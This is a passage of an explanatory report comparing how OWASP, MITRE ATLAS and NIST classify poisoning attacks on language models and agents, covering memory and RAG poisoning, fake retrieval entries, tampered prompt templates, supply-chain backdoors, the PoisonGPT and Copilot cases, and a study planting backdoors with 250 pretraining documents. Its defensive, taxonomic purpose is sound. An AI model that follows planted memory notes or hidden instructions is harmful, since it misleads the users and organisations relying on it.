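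### ASI06 and the memory of agents

OWASP publishes a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and act over several steps without a person approving each one. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vendor's reference page, dates the list's first edition to 9 December 2025. The list has its own identifiers, and its sixth entry, ASI06, is Memory and Context Poisoning, which CyberSaint describes as planting false information in what an agent will later treat as its own knowledge.

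An agent's memory is what it keeps from earlier work to reuse, such as a customer's preferences or a summary of a past conversation. The software may store this memory in a vector database and search it exactly as it searches documents. The main difference is that people or an indexing program add documents to a collection, while an agent usually writes its own memory as it works, based on whatever it has just read.

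In the refund example, a customer might tell the retailer's agent that a manager has given her a one-year refund period and ask it to remember this. The agent saves a note, and a month later it retrieves the note, treats the claim as established and issues a refund. The customer did this without permission to upload documents. The retailer could check the contractor's page against the policy its managers approved, but it has no original to check the note against. The note might do less damage than the false page, because many systems keep a separate memory for each user, while everyone who asks about refunds can receive the page.

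An agent's memory can also get worse without further action by the attacker, because an agent that acts on a false note may write new notes based on it. PointGuard AI, which sells protection for agents, describes two related patterns in *OWASP ASI06*, in which repeated small corruptions gradually shift what an agent has stored, or corrupted memory spreads between agents that work together.

ASI06 covers more than memory of this kind. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* lists its targets as RAG stores, memory and context windows. A context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, and an early draft of the entry, *ASI06*, treats it as a memory system too. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI06 Explained* divides the entry into RAG poisoning, memory poisoning and context-window saturation. In saturation, the attacker supplies so much text that it crowds out legitimate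 material, and needn't leave anything in storage.

The contractor's refund page therefore also falls under ASI06 if an agent reads it. Some access failures may too, since PointGuard AI, a vendor, assigns leaks between tenants' vectors to ASI06, although LLM08 already covered them and they involve no false information. The vendor's classification may be looser than OWASP's own. Still, ASI06 is closer than LLM08 to a pure poisoning entry, as its title suggests. Everything it covers happens after training, so it is not specific to a training stage.

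### The borders in the 2026 edition

Secondary accounts of the 2026 edition disagree about how much LLM09 has changed. Invicti lists its scope as unchanged. HackerDNA says the entry applies wherever a similarity search sits between a data source and the prompt, including in RAG, agent memory stored as vectors, semantic caches (which reuse an earlier answer when a new question is similar enough) and deduplication. An SC Media article produced with OWASP also includes AI memory and semantic search. The 2025 text refers only to RAG, so the list of systems has probably grown even if the kinds of risk are the same.

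The boundary with prompt injection is clearer than before. According to HackerDNA, attacks under LLM09 exploit the geometry of the vector space, meaning which texts lie close to which questions, while prompt injection exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions. Many LLM09 attacks therefore work even when the retrieved text contains nothing malicious. The first refund page falls under LLM09, and the hidden line in the second falls under LLM01. The search itself can also leak information. If it runs across every tenant's documents before the application checks permissions, an attacker can learn about another customer's files from the number of results, their similarity scores or the response time, without receiving any documents.

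Persistence doesn't separate the entries. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM list expanded the prompt injection entry to cover persistence in memory, where an injection lasts just as it does in a RAG collection. This conflicts with Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06*, which claims that prompt injection "resets when the session ends" while ASI06 attacks last, and with CyberSaint, which describes the LLM list's risks as bounded by the session. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of ASI06 describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code, as a way to turn a routine developer workflow into "persistent prompt injection".

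OWASP does not seem to have settled where this entry ends and the poisoning entry, now LLM05, begins. CyberSaint still includes embedding data in its one-line definition of LLM05. It is a weak source on the details, because it puts fine-tuning subversion under Hidden Context Exposure, while Invicti puts it under LLM05. HackerDNA says poisoning can occur during pretraining, fine-tuning, embedding creation or retrieval augmentation. If this reflects OWASP's text, the overlap has grown since 2025, because the poisoning entry now mentions retrieval explicitly.

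HackerDNA's description is also hard to apply to retrieval. HackerDNA contrasts poisoning, where the harmful behaviour is "baked in", with behaviour that an attacker injects while the system runs. It says a victim of poisoning must revalidate data, retrain or replace the model, but the retailer only has to delete the false page and its vectors.

OWASP draws its most explicit border between its LLM list and its agentic list. Invicti reports that the LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that has become an actor, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. The retailer's assistant is a component while it only answers questions. If the retailer lets it issue refunds, it becomes an actor, and the contractor's page, though unchanged, falls under ASI06. The page also stays under LLM09, because OWASP presents the two lists as complementary.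 SC Media reports that the 2026 guidance emphasises how far AI security risks now overlap.

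## The OWASP AI Exchange's division by place of attack

OWASP's AI Exchange, a free online guide of more than 300 pages, divides poisoning by where the attacker acts. It is separate from OWASP's two Top 10 lists. Rob van der Veer, who works on international AI security standards, founded it in 2022. More than 170 experts now write it, and they revise it continuously instead of publishing editions. The guide covers all kinds of AI, including language models, fraud detectors and rule-based expert systems. Its opening chapter, *AI Security Overview*, contrasts this coverage with a top 10, "which is more for awareness".

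The Exchange sorts threats first by what the attacker damages and then by the place of attack. Poisoning damages the integrity of a model's behaviour. An attacker can poison a model by breaking into the environment where engineers build it, corrupting something a supplier provides, or reaching the system while it runs.

### Four kinds of poisoning and a fifth place to attack

OWASP uses "broad model poisoning" to mean all poisoning that happens during development, including data poisoning. This is much wider than the usual meaning of model poisoning. OWASP's *Development-time threats* defines three types of it. A fourth category, outside broad model poisoning, covers data that the software adds to prompts at run time.

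- Data poisoning is the manipulation of data that a model learns from. The attacker may change the data in the developer's database, on its way there or at a supplier. Another route is to feed bad entries to a running system that learns from its users, for example by posting fake product reviews.
- Direct development-time model poisoning covers changes to the model, or to anything that produces it other than the training data. The attacker may edit the weights, replace the whole model, or alter the code, configuration or architecture. OWASP also includes malicious code that runs when someone loads the model file.
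- Supply-chain model poisoning occurs when an organisation obtains a trained model that someone has already manipulated, whether through its training data or by editing its weights. If the organisation trains the model further, OWASP calls this a transfer learning attack.
- Augmentation data manipulation happens at run time. Augmentation data is anything the software adds to a model's prompt, including retrieved documents, an agent's memory and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

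OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* adds direct runtime model poisoning, in which an attacker changes the weights of a deployed model. OWASP therefore classifies the same edit to a model file as a different threat before and after deployment.

The OWASP AI Exchange organises threats by development and run time, stages that are close to the two phases in NIST's 2019 draft. It has no category for either pretraining or fine-tuning, and its summary table puts both in a single row, "data poisoning of train/finetune data".

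### How retrieval got its own category

In the May 2024 version of OWASP's *Development-time threats*, the three types were data poisoning, development-time model poisoning and transfer learning attack. OWASP had no separate category for poisoned retrieval data. It reasoned that a RAG collection controls a model's behaviour just as training data does, so it should have the same protection.

By 2025, OWASP had renamed the third type supply-chain model poisoning. The new name fits better, because the 2024 definition already included models that the buyer uses without further training. In the 2025 version, OWASP still told organisations using RAG to prevent "data poisoning of your retrieval repository". The April copy of OWASP's *AI Exchange* (2026) lists augmentation data manipulation as a threat with its own control. The common account of poisoning categories is therefore partly right, since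 OWASP gave a separate entry to something it had treated as data poisoning. But the new entry covers an attack at run time, and OWASP kept the training stages together.

The separation is also incomplete. OWASP still defines data poisoning to include data for in-context learning, which the model receives in its prompt. In its overview of RAG, OWASP lists planted documents as data poisoning, then describes augmentation data manipulation as a broader category that also covers forged dates and altered embeddings. A planted document therefore fits both categories. Tampering with stored vectors has a clearer place in the AI Exchange than in the LLM list, because OWASP names vector index manipulation as a special form of augmentation data manipulation.

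OWASP's older Machine Learning Security Top 10, from 2023, has separate entries for data poisoning, transfer learning attacks and model poisoning, the same three-way division that the Exchange had in May 2024. Whether anyone still maintains this list is unconfirmed. OWASP still cites the list's data poisoning entry as ML02:2023, alongside the 2026 identifier for the LLM list's entry, which suggests that no newer edition has replaced the 2023 one. However, when OWASP describes its main AI projects, it names the Exchange, the project behind the LLM list and a verification standard, but not the Machine Learning Security Top 10.

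### The same attack from three positions

OWASP helps readers find the threats that apply to them by asking, "Who trains/finetunes the model?" If a supplier does, the reader should consider supply-chain model poisoning. Readers who train or fine-tune the model themselves should consider data poisoning and direct development-time model poisoning. Poisoned pretraining data therefore counts as data poisoning for the organisation that trained the model and as supply-chain model poisoning for anyone who obtained the model.

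Suppose a software company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it into a coding assistant, connects it to internal documentation and later sells the fine-tuned model to a bank. An attacker wants the assistant to recommend an insecure way of storing passwords. The table applies OWASP's definitions to five ways the attacker could do this.

| What the attacker does | Category for the original developer | Category for the software company | Category for the bank |
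|---|---|---|---|
| Plants bad tutorials in the pretraining data | Data poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning |
| Edits the original weights before release | Direct development-time model poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning |
| Adds bad answers to the company's fine-tuning data | Not affected | Data poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning |
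| Edits the fine-tuned weights before the sale | Not affected | Direct development-time model poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning |
| Plants a tutorial in the company's documentation | Not affected | Augmentation data manipulation | Not affected |

The company has to answer OWASP's question both ways, because the supplier did the pretraining and the company did the fine-tuning. In 2025, OWASP allowed for this by warning organisations that do their own fine-tuning about both poisoned data and poisoned pretrained models. The question in the current version omits that warning, so a company that answers only "we do" could overlook the model it downloaded. OWASP's other advice, to record responsibilities for each component instead of giving the whole product one label, would prevent this mistake.

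"Supply chain" in the category's name refers only to models. If the company buys its fine-tuning examples from a contractor who has slipped in the bad advice, OWASP classes this as data poisoning, even though the poison comes from a supplier. The company receives the examples and can inspect them before training, which it can't do with the data behind a downloaded model.

OWASP's definitions overlap for the attack in the first row of the table. The software company could also call it data poisoning, because OWASP's list of ways to poison data includes changing the data at a supplier that trains a model and then provides it. Supply-chain model poisoning is the more useful label for the company, just as Supply Chain was the more useful entry in the LLM list for a downloaded backdoor. OWASP's cross-references support both choices by linking supply-chain model poisoning to the LLM list's Supply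 Chain entry and data poisoning to its Data and Model Poisoning entry.

### Which controls go with which threat

OWASP lists controls under each threat. In the table below, "supplier" means the organisation that made the model has to apply the control, because the buyer can't.

| Control | Data poisoning | Direct development-time model poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning | Augmentation data manipulation |
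|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the effect of unwanted behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain management | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Development security and data segregation | Yes | Yes | Supplier | Yes |
| Confidential computing, which hides data and weights from engineers | Yes | Yes | Supplier | No |
| Model ensemble | Yes | Yes | Supplier | No |
| Data quality control | Yes | No | Supplier | Partly |
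| Adding clean training data, or distorting untrusted data | Yes | No | Supplier | No |
| Poison-robust model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Augmentation data integrity | No | No | No | Yes |

Limiting the effect of unwanted behaviour, which includes human oversight and giving the model few privileges, applies to every threat because it doesn't depend on how the model went wrong. The two "partly" entries reflect advice that OWASP gives outside the threat's own list of controls. OWASP recommends supply chain management where another company provides the embedding model or vector database, and data quality checks before data enters a prompt as well as before training.

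For a downloaded model, supply chain management starts with verifying the file. The company can compare the file's hash, a short value computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. This catches a file that someone swapped after release, but a match doesn't show that the training data was clean. To assess the data, the company depends on the developer's records and on tests. OWASP warns that model providers are typically not very open about their security measures.

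The company has more options with its own fine-tuning data. It can store a hash of each record to detect later changes, search for statistical outliers, or measure how individual records affect the model's performance. OWASP suggests removing records that deviate strongly and investigating those that deviate moderately. An attacker can avoid detection by making bad records resemble good ones. For example, a fluent answer with one insecure line of code might pass. Adding noise or otherwise distorting the data may break a backdoor's trigger, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can alter the data afterwards. OWASP therefore recommends a separate training environment with restricted access.

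OWASP labels data quality control and the two controls on training data "pre-training", and it labels the poison-robust model control "post-training". "Pre-training" here means that the control cannot be applied to an already trained model. It doesn't refer to the pretraining stage, and the company should use these controls on its fine-tuning data too.

A poison-robust model is one that has been made less sensitive to poisoned data, which its owner can try to do after training. One method, pruning, removes parts of the network that the model doesn't need for its intended task, in the hope of removing the backdoor with them. Another is to fine-tune the model on clean data. A version of this called Selective Amnesia first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels, so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then reteaches it the task with correctly labelled examples. OWASP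 reports that this can work with 0.1% of the original training data and that, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch.

That result is weak evidence about large language models. An MNIST classifier has only ten possible answers, and 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token corpus would still be 11 billion tokens. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning, which is another reason for the company not to assume that its ordinary fine-tuning will clean the downloaded model. These methods also require access to the weights, so a customer of a closed model can't use them.

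OWASP has changed how it describes model ensembles, which compare the outputs of several models and ignore one that disagrees with the rest. In May 2024, OWASP recommended training each model in a separately protected environment, which would help against an attacker who reached only one environment. The current method splits the training data randomly between the models, and OWASP notes that it becomes less effective as the number of poisoned samples grows. The newer method is aimed at poisoned data, but OWASP still lists it as a defence against broad model poisoning.

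Augmentation data integrity is the only control in the table listed for a single threat. OWASP recommends treating stored content as untrusted, recording who wrote each item and when, restricting who can write to the store, and quarantining items that fail checks. In its example, which resembles the false refund policy, someone includes a made-up return policy in a support request, an agent saves a summary in a shared store, and other agents repeat the policy to customers. OWASP acknowledges that malicious updates are still hard to tell from legitimate ones at scale, so restricting write access matters even when detection fails.

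### Compared with a ranked list

The Exchange's main advantage over the LLM list is that its categories show who can act. The LLM list's "Data and Model Poisoning" entry applies equally to the software company and the bank, although only the company can inspect the fine-tuning data. Under the Exchange's scheme, the bank's category directs it to check its supplier. The Exchange also isn't limited to ten entries, so OWASP can include a threat such as tampering with a live model's weights without removing another. Readers can rule out threats that don't apply to their system and work with a shorter list.

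In exchange, readers lose the ranking. OWASP asks each organisation to make its own estimates of likelihood and impact, which is sensible but gives a small team less help deciding where to start. The bank also loses information about which stage was attacked. "Supply-chain model poisoning" covers four of the five attacks in the example, and the label doesn't show whether the bank needs a new base model or only a new round of fine-tuning.

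Categories that depend on the reader's position also make incident counts hard to combine. If the company and the bank both report the poisoned fine-tuning data, one attack appears as two different threats, and a researcher would need to know each organisation's role to match the reports. A record that uses the Exchange's categories also needs a date, because the Exchange is continuously revised. A document planted in a RAG collection was classed as data poisoning in 2025 and may be classed as augmentation data manipulation now.

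## MITRE ATLAS's techniques for poisoning

MITRE ATLAS classifies attacks by what the attacker does, so its categories depend less on who reports an attack than the AI Exchange's categories do. For example, if someone corrupts a software company's fine-tuning data and the company sells the resulting model to a bank, corrupting the data is the same technique whether the company or the bank reports it. The model's arrival at the bank is a further step in the same attack. ATLAS has one main technique for corrupting training data at any stage, and several for corrupting the data a finished system retrieves or stores in memory.

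### Tactics and techniques

ATLAS's tactics are the "why" of an attack at a given moment and its techniques are the "how", as Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from a security company, puts it. The July 2026 release of the data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, and four of them matter most for poisoning during development:

- Resource Development: the attacker makes, buys or steals things to use later.
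- Initial Access: the attacker gets a first foothold in the target system.
- Persistence: the attacker keeps that foothold when the victim restarts machines or changes passwords.
- AI Attack Staging: the attacker prepares the attack on the target model, for example by poisoning it.

A tactic therefore identifies an action's role in the attacker's plan, not its stage in the model's development, and one technique can serve several tactics. PromptRiskDB (a third-party copy of ATLAS data) and the cloud security company Wiz both list poisoning training data under Resource Development and Persistence. Corrupting a public dataset before approaching any victim is Resource Development. If an attacker has already broken into a company and alters its training records, the tactic is Persistence, because the effect can outlast the break-in.

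In ATLAS, the tactic shows whether the attacker already had access to the victim, but not which training stage was targeted. An attacker with or without that access could poison a pretraining corpus or a fine-tuning set. Splitting the technique by stage would therefore add a distinction that the rest of the structure doesn't use.

The table lists the main techniques for poisoning before deployment. "Inferred" means that the tactic comes from comparing MITRE's definitions of the technique and the tactic.

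| Technique | What the attacker does | Tactic | Created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Manipulates data for training or fine-tuning | Resource Development, Persistence | May 2021 |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000) and Models (AML.T0115.001) | Puts a poisoned dataset or model where victims may find it | Resource Development (inferred for models) | By July 2026; replaces an older technique for datasets |
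| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) | Compromises a source of data that the victim relies on | Initial Access (inferred) | May 2021 |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | Compromises a model that the victim gets from outside | Initial Access (inferred) | May 2021 |
| Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | Changes the model or the components bundled with it | Persistence, AI Attack Staging (inferred) | May 2021 |

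### One entry for all training data

For most of its history, AML.T0020 was called "Poison Training Data", and MITRE defined it as poisoning "datasets used by an AI model" by changing the data or its labels. That definition did not name a training stage. In the July 2026 release, the technique is called "Training Data Poisoning", and the definition refers to data used "for training or fine-tuning an AI model". MITRE lists 31 July as the date of its latest edit to the entry.

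ATLAS's definition therefore now mentions fine-tuning, which it didn't before, but fine-tuning still has no separate entry. The definition doesn't use the word "pretraining", which presumably falls under "training", along with the ordinary training of an image classifier. MITRE often divides techniques into sub-techniques with their own identifiers, but it hasn't divided AML.T0020.

MITRE also broadened the definition in other ways. The older text described a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a trigger activates later. The current text also includes targeted errors, bias, unsafe behaviour and poor performance. The attacker's methods now include manipulating feedback and data collection. This wording seems to cover the human comparisons that developers use to train a scoring model, and the messages that users sent to the chatbot Tay, which kept learning after its release. The older definition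 fitted the Tay incident less well because users needed no trigger.

Because ATLAS covers pretraining and fine-tuning poisoning in one entry, they share one maturity rating. MITRE introduced these ratings in September 2025 (*Updates*, 2025). A technique is "Feasible" if researchers have shown that it works, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. MITRE rates Training Data Poisoning as Realized, but an incident like Tay would be enough to justify that rating, so a developer can't tell from it whether anyone has poisoned a pretraining corpus in a real attack. Separate sub-techniques for pretraining and fine-tuning could have separate ratings.

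MITRE has one other technique for corrupt datasets, Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059), created in March 2025. The attacker corrupts part of a dataset so that people trust it less and waste time correcting errors. The victim may never train a model on the dataset. MITRE separated this technique by the harm the attacker intends, and it too applies to data for any stage.

### Publishing, supply chains and altered models

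MITRE originally had a separate top-level technique for publishing poisoned data, Publish Poisoned Datasets (AML.T0019), which PromptRiskDB lists under Resource Development. The July 2026 release no longer includes that technique. MITRE now uses Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), which has one sub-technique for datasets and another for models. A company whose records use the old identifier has to map it to the new one before comparing those records with newer ones.

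AI Supply Chain Compromise describes how the poison reaches the victim. Its sub-techniques are divided by what the victim gets from outside: data, models, software, container images (ready-to-run software packages) or tools for AI agents. MITRE added the sub-technique for agent tools in March 2026. The data sub-technique also covers labelling. If a company keeps its dataset private but pays another firm to label it, an attacker can poison the dataset by changing that firm's labels.

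The sub-technique for models, AML.T0010.003, mentions fine-tuning only as something the victim does. MITRE explains that organisations most commonly download an open-source model as a base and tune it on a smaller private dataset. The base model might contain a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data, or someone might have altered its weights later. The sub-technique covers both cases, so the identifier alone doesn't show which one occurred.

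Manipulate AI Model describes the changes themselves and has four sub-techniques:

- Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000): the attacker changes the weights, whether by editing them directly, training on poisoned data, fine-tuning the model further or interfering with training in another way.
- Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001): the attacker adds or removes layers or processing steps. A small extra network can act as a backdoor by changing the output for certain inputs.
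- Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002): the attacker puts malicious code in the model file, as in the malicious pickle files that OWASP describes in its poisoning entry.
- Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003): the attacker changes the templates or settings that turn a conversation into the text the model receives.

MITRE created the sub-technique for prompt construction on 31 July 2026. It applies to file formats such as GGUF, which can store a prompt template in the same file as the weights. An attacker who edits the template can add a hidden instruction to later requests. This edit does not change the weights, so retraining them would not remove the instruction. The owner has to replace or repair the template.

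"Poison AI Model" (AML.T0018.000) doesn't quite match the usual meaning of model poisoning. It includes training on poisoned data, which would usually count as data poisoning, so it overlaps with "Poison Training Data" (AML.T0020). MITRE puts malware and changes to the architecture in other sub-techniques.

One way to separate Training Data Poisoning from Poison AI Model is by who runs the training. If a developer unknowingly trains on records that an attacker has corrupted, Training Data Poisoning applies. If the attacker runs the training and passes on the finished model, Poison AI Model fits better. It would also fit an employee who deliberately fine-tunes a company's model to stop refusing dangerous requests. MITRE doesn't state this rule, but it follows the difference between manipulating data and manipulating a model.

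ATLAS divides attacks on a model's development by whether the attacker changes data, weights, architecture, code or prompt templates. The same attack can fall in the same category at any training stage.

### New techniques for attacks after training

ATLAS launched in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques, according to MITRE (2021). By September 2025, MITRE counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. In that time, Training Data Poisoning remained one technique, while MITRE added a group of techniques for poisoning the material that a finished system reads.

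| Technique | What the attacker does | Tactic | Created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064) | Finds out which sources a RAG system searches | Reconnaissance (inferred) | 12 March 2025 |
| Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | Writes content for the system to retrieve | Resource Development (inferred) | 12 March 2025 |
| RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Gets malicious content into data that the system indexes | Persistence | 12 March 2025 |
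| False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) | Hides a fake document inside a real entry | Defense Evasion | 12 March 2025 |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | Corrupts an agent's memory or an ongoing conversation | Persistence (inferred) | 30 September 2025 |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Corrupts data that an agent reads through its tools | Persistence (inferred) | 25 November 2025 |

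MITRE added AI Agent Context Poisoning in the September 2025 release, according to the change log. The other dates are creation dates from MITRE's data file and are only approximate. For example, the log lists a sub-technique for triggered prompt injection among the September additions, but the file gives its creation date as 4 November.

#### Steps in a retrieval attack

MITRE divides retrieval poisoning into steps, but it doesn't divide training by stage. Zenity Labs describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's files. Copilot gives the victim the attacker's bank details while citing a reputable file, and the victim sends money to that account. Zenity worked with MITRE to turn the case into several new techniques, including Gather RAG-Indexed Targets.

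The attacker would first find out which files or messages the assistant can search. The next step, Retrieval Content Crafting, would be to write text that closely matches a likely question, such as a request for a supplier's bank details. RAG Poisoning is getting that text into a place that the system indexes. If a filter rejects the document, the attacker has crafted the content but hasn't poisoned the collection.

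False RAG Entry Injection covers how the attacker hides the content. Suppose the contractor in the clothing-retailer example uploads a page about parcel tracking. Part of the page imitates the layout of a separate search result, with the heading "Refund policy" and an invented author and date. When the software retrieves the page, the language model may treat that part as a second document.

An employee who searches the database for a false refund policy will find no record with that title, because the policy exists only as text within the parcel-tracking page. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* explains that this bypasses data monitoring tools and prevents anyone from deleting the false document directly. The employee has to find and clean the page that contains it. PromptRiskDB lists False RAG Entry Injection under Defense Evasion and RAG Poisoning under Persistence. Both techniques affect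 the same collection at the same point in the system's life, but they serve different purposes for the attacker.

#### What an agent remembers and reads

AI Agent Context Poisoning has sub-techniques for memory and threads. In memory poisoning, the attacker plants information that the software keeps for later conversations, like the customer's false claim that a manager had promised her a one-year refund period. In thread poisoning, the effect lasts only for the rest of one conversation, but that conversation may include many people. In MITRE's example, one person's malicious message in a shared Slack channel can affect an agent's later replies to everyone else.

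AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning covers sources that an agent reaches through its tools, such as a code repository or a customer database. The older definition, in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, referred to placing malicious content on the victim's system. MITRE rewrote it on 31 July 2026 to include outside data services that the agent uses. The new text also explains how to classify similar attacks:

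- If the agent reads the content on a website that the attacker controls, the technique may be Drive-by Compromise.
- If the attacker submits it through the victim's own public-facing application, such as a support desk, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application may apply as well.
- If a malicious tool changes its own results, the technique is a form of AI Agent Tool Poisoning. The tool is at fault, not the data it searches.

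MITRE doesn't draw a similar boundary between tool data poisoning and RAG Poisoning. The new definition of tool data poisoning includes knowledge bases and search indexes, so a false document in a collection that an agent searches through a tool could fall under both. MITRE's entries for run-time poisoning can therefore overlap, much as OWASP's do.

#### Embeddings

None of the techniques in either table is specific to embeddings. Corrupting the data that trains an embedding model fits Training Data Poisoning, because an embedding model is an AI model. Planting a document for the software to embed and retrieve is RAG Poisoning. Tampering with stored vectors is probably closest to RAG Poisoning, because it has the same purpose, but the definition doesn't clearly include it. MITRE defines RAG Poisoning as putting malicious content into indexed data, and an attacker who alters only the vectors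 leaves the content unchanged.

#### Why the detail is after training

MITRE's recent work helps to explain the imbalance. Cunningham and Dotter describe an expansion focused on AI agents and large language models, because agents that act with little human oversight give attackers new opportunities. They also report that the Secure AI project contributed more than 20 case studies. A knowledge base that grows from incidents and demonstrations will gain the most detail where people are finding new attacks, so the lack of a separate pretraining technique doesn't show that MITRE considers pretraining attacks unlikely or unimportant.

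ATLAS has a stage-specific entry for retrieval but not for training, so the common account of a move towards stage-specific entries is only partly right. MITRE created RAG Poisoning as a new technique rather than splitting it off from AML.T0020. The July 2026 edit added the word "fine-tuning" but still left training data in one entry.

### PoisonGPT as a sequence of techniques

An ATLAS case study breaks an incident into a series of techniques. In November 2023, MITRE announced case studies that included PoisonGPT, Mithril Security's demonstration that someone could modify a pretrained language model to return false facts. The sequence below is a reconstruction that applies the July 2026 definitions to that demonstration, not MITRE's own list of steps.

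1. Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0002.001). The attacker obtains a public pretrained model.
2. Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000). The attacker changes the weights so that the model gives a false answer.
3. Verify Attack (AML.T0042). The attacker checks that the change works.
4. Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0115.001). The attacker uploads the altered model to Hugging Face.
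5. AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003). In a real attack, a victim would download the model and use it in an application.

OWASP's LLM list would split this between its poisoning and Supply Chain entries, while ATLAS shows how one step leads to the next.

ATLAS doesn't divide training by stage, but the order of the techniques can indicate when poisoning happened. In PoisonGPT, the attacker obtained a finished model before poisoning it, so the poisoning must have happened after pretraining. The order doesn't show whether the attacker edited the weights directly or fine-tuned the model, since AML.T0018.000 covers both.

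This approach also works for Tay, whose attackers reached the model through a public product. A reconstruction would start with AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047), continue with Training Data Poisoning and end with Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031), in which the attacker makes a model perform worse so that people lose confidence in it. Use of the live product indicates that the bad data arrived after release.

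The argument fails for poisoned public datasets. Suppose one attacker corrupts a large collection of web text, and another corrupts a small set of questions and ideal answers. Both publish their datasets on the same site. One developer uses the web text for pretraining, and another uses the questions and answers for fine-tuning. The sequence is the same in each case:

1. Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020)
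2. Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000)
3. AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002)

A written account of each incident would probably cover which dataset the developer used and why, so a reader could work out which stage was poisoned, but someone who searches or counts incidents by identifier could not. The stage matters because repairing the pretrained model may take a much larger training run than repairing the fine-tuned one. The base model's developer may also be a different company from the one that discovers the problem, and the identifiers don't show which company has to act.

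The missing stage also matters when analysts compare attacks to decide where to intervene. MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without constant supervision. It mapped the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and drew the steps as a flow to identify "chokepoint techniques", which attackers rely on and defenders can therefore try to block. If analysts did the same for a set of poisoning incidents, AML.T0020 might look like one chokepoint, even though it could combine web pages that a model developer scraped for pretraining with customer records that another company used for fine-tuning. Neither organisation could protect the other's data.

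An organisation can record the training stage and the affected dataset beside the ATLAS identifier. It should also record the ATLAS release, because MITRE now publishes updates monthly and has changed both the name of AML.T0020 and the identifiers for publishing poisoned data.

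## Five poisoning attacks classified under each framework

Researchers have published attacks at each of the entry points described so far, so the frameworks can be compared on real cases. Two of the five attacks below poison a language model's training data, one during pretraining and one during fine-tuning. Of the other three, one alters a finished model's weights, one plants documents in a RAG collection, and one corrupts the training of an embedding model. Each can be classified under NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025), OWASP's 2026 list and the July 2026 release of ATLAS.

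NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) groups attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: loss of availability, integrity or privacy, or misuse of the model. A further group covers the supply chain and contains only model poisoning (NISTAML.051). Data poisoning has the same identifier, NISTAML.013, at every training stage. Two narrower types have their own identifiers: backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) and targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), which changes a model's answers to particular queries.

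### Pretraining poisoning with 250 documents

Studies of pretraining poisoning used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). For their largest model, 0.1% of the training data would have been 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used.

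The team pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which produced 72 models in total.

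The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token, so gibberish scores high. An increase of more than 50 counted as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size.

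Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and still learned the backdoor. Seven months earlier, Vassilev and colleagues had written that poisoning may be practical because it needs "a relatively small portion of the total dataset". The new results suggest that a developer should ask how many poisoned documents an attacker can place, since the same number of documents is a smaller portion of a larger dataset.

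It's less clear whether 250 documents would be enough elsewhere. The study tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the pattern continues in much larger ones. The team chose gibberish, a simple behaviour, partly because they could measure it during pretraining, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. In a second experiment, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

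#### What removed the pretraining backdoor

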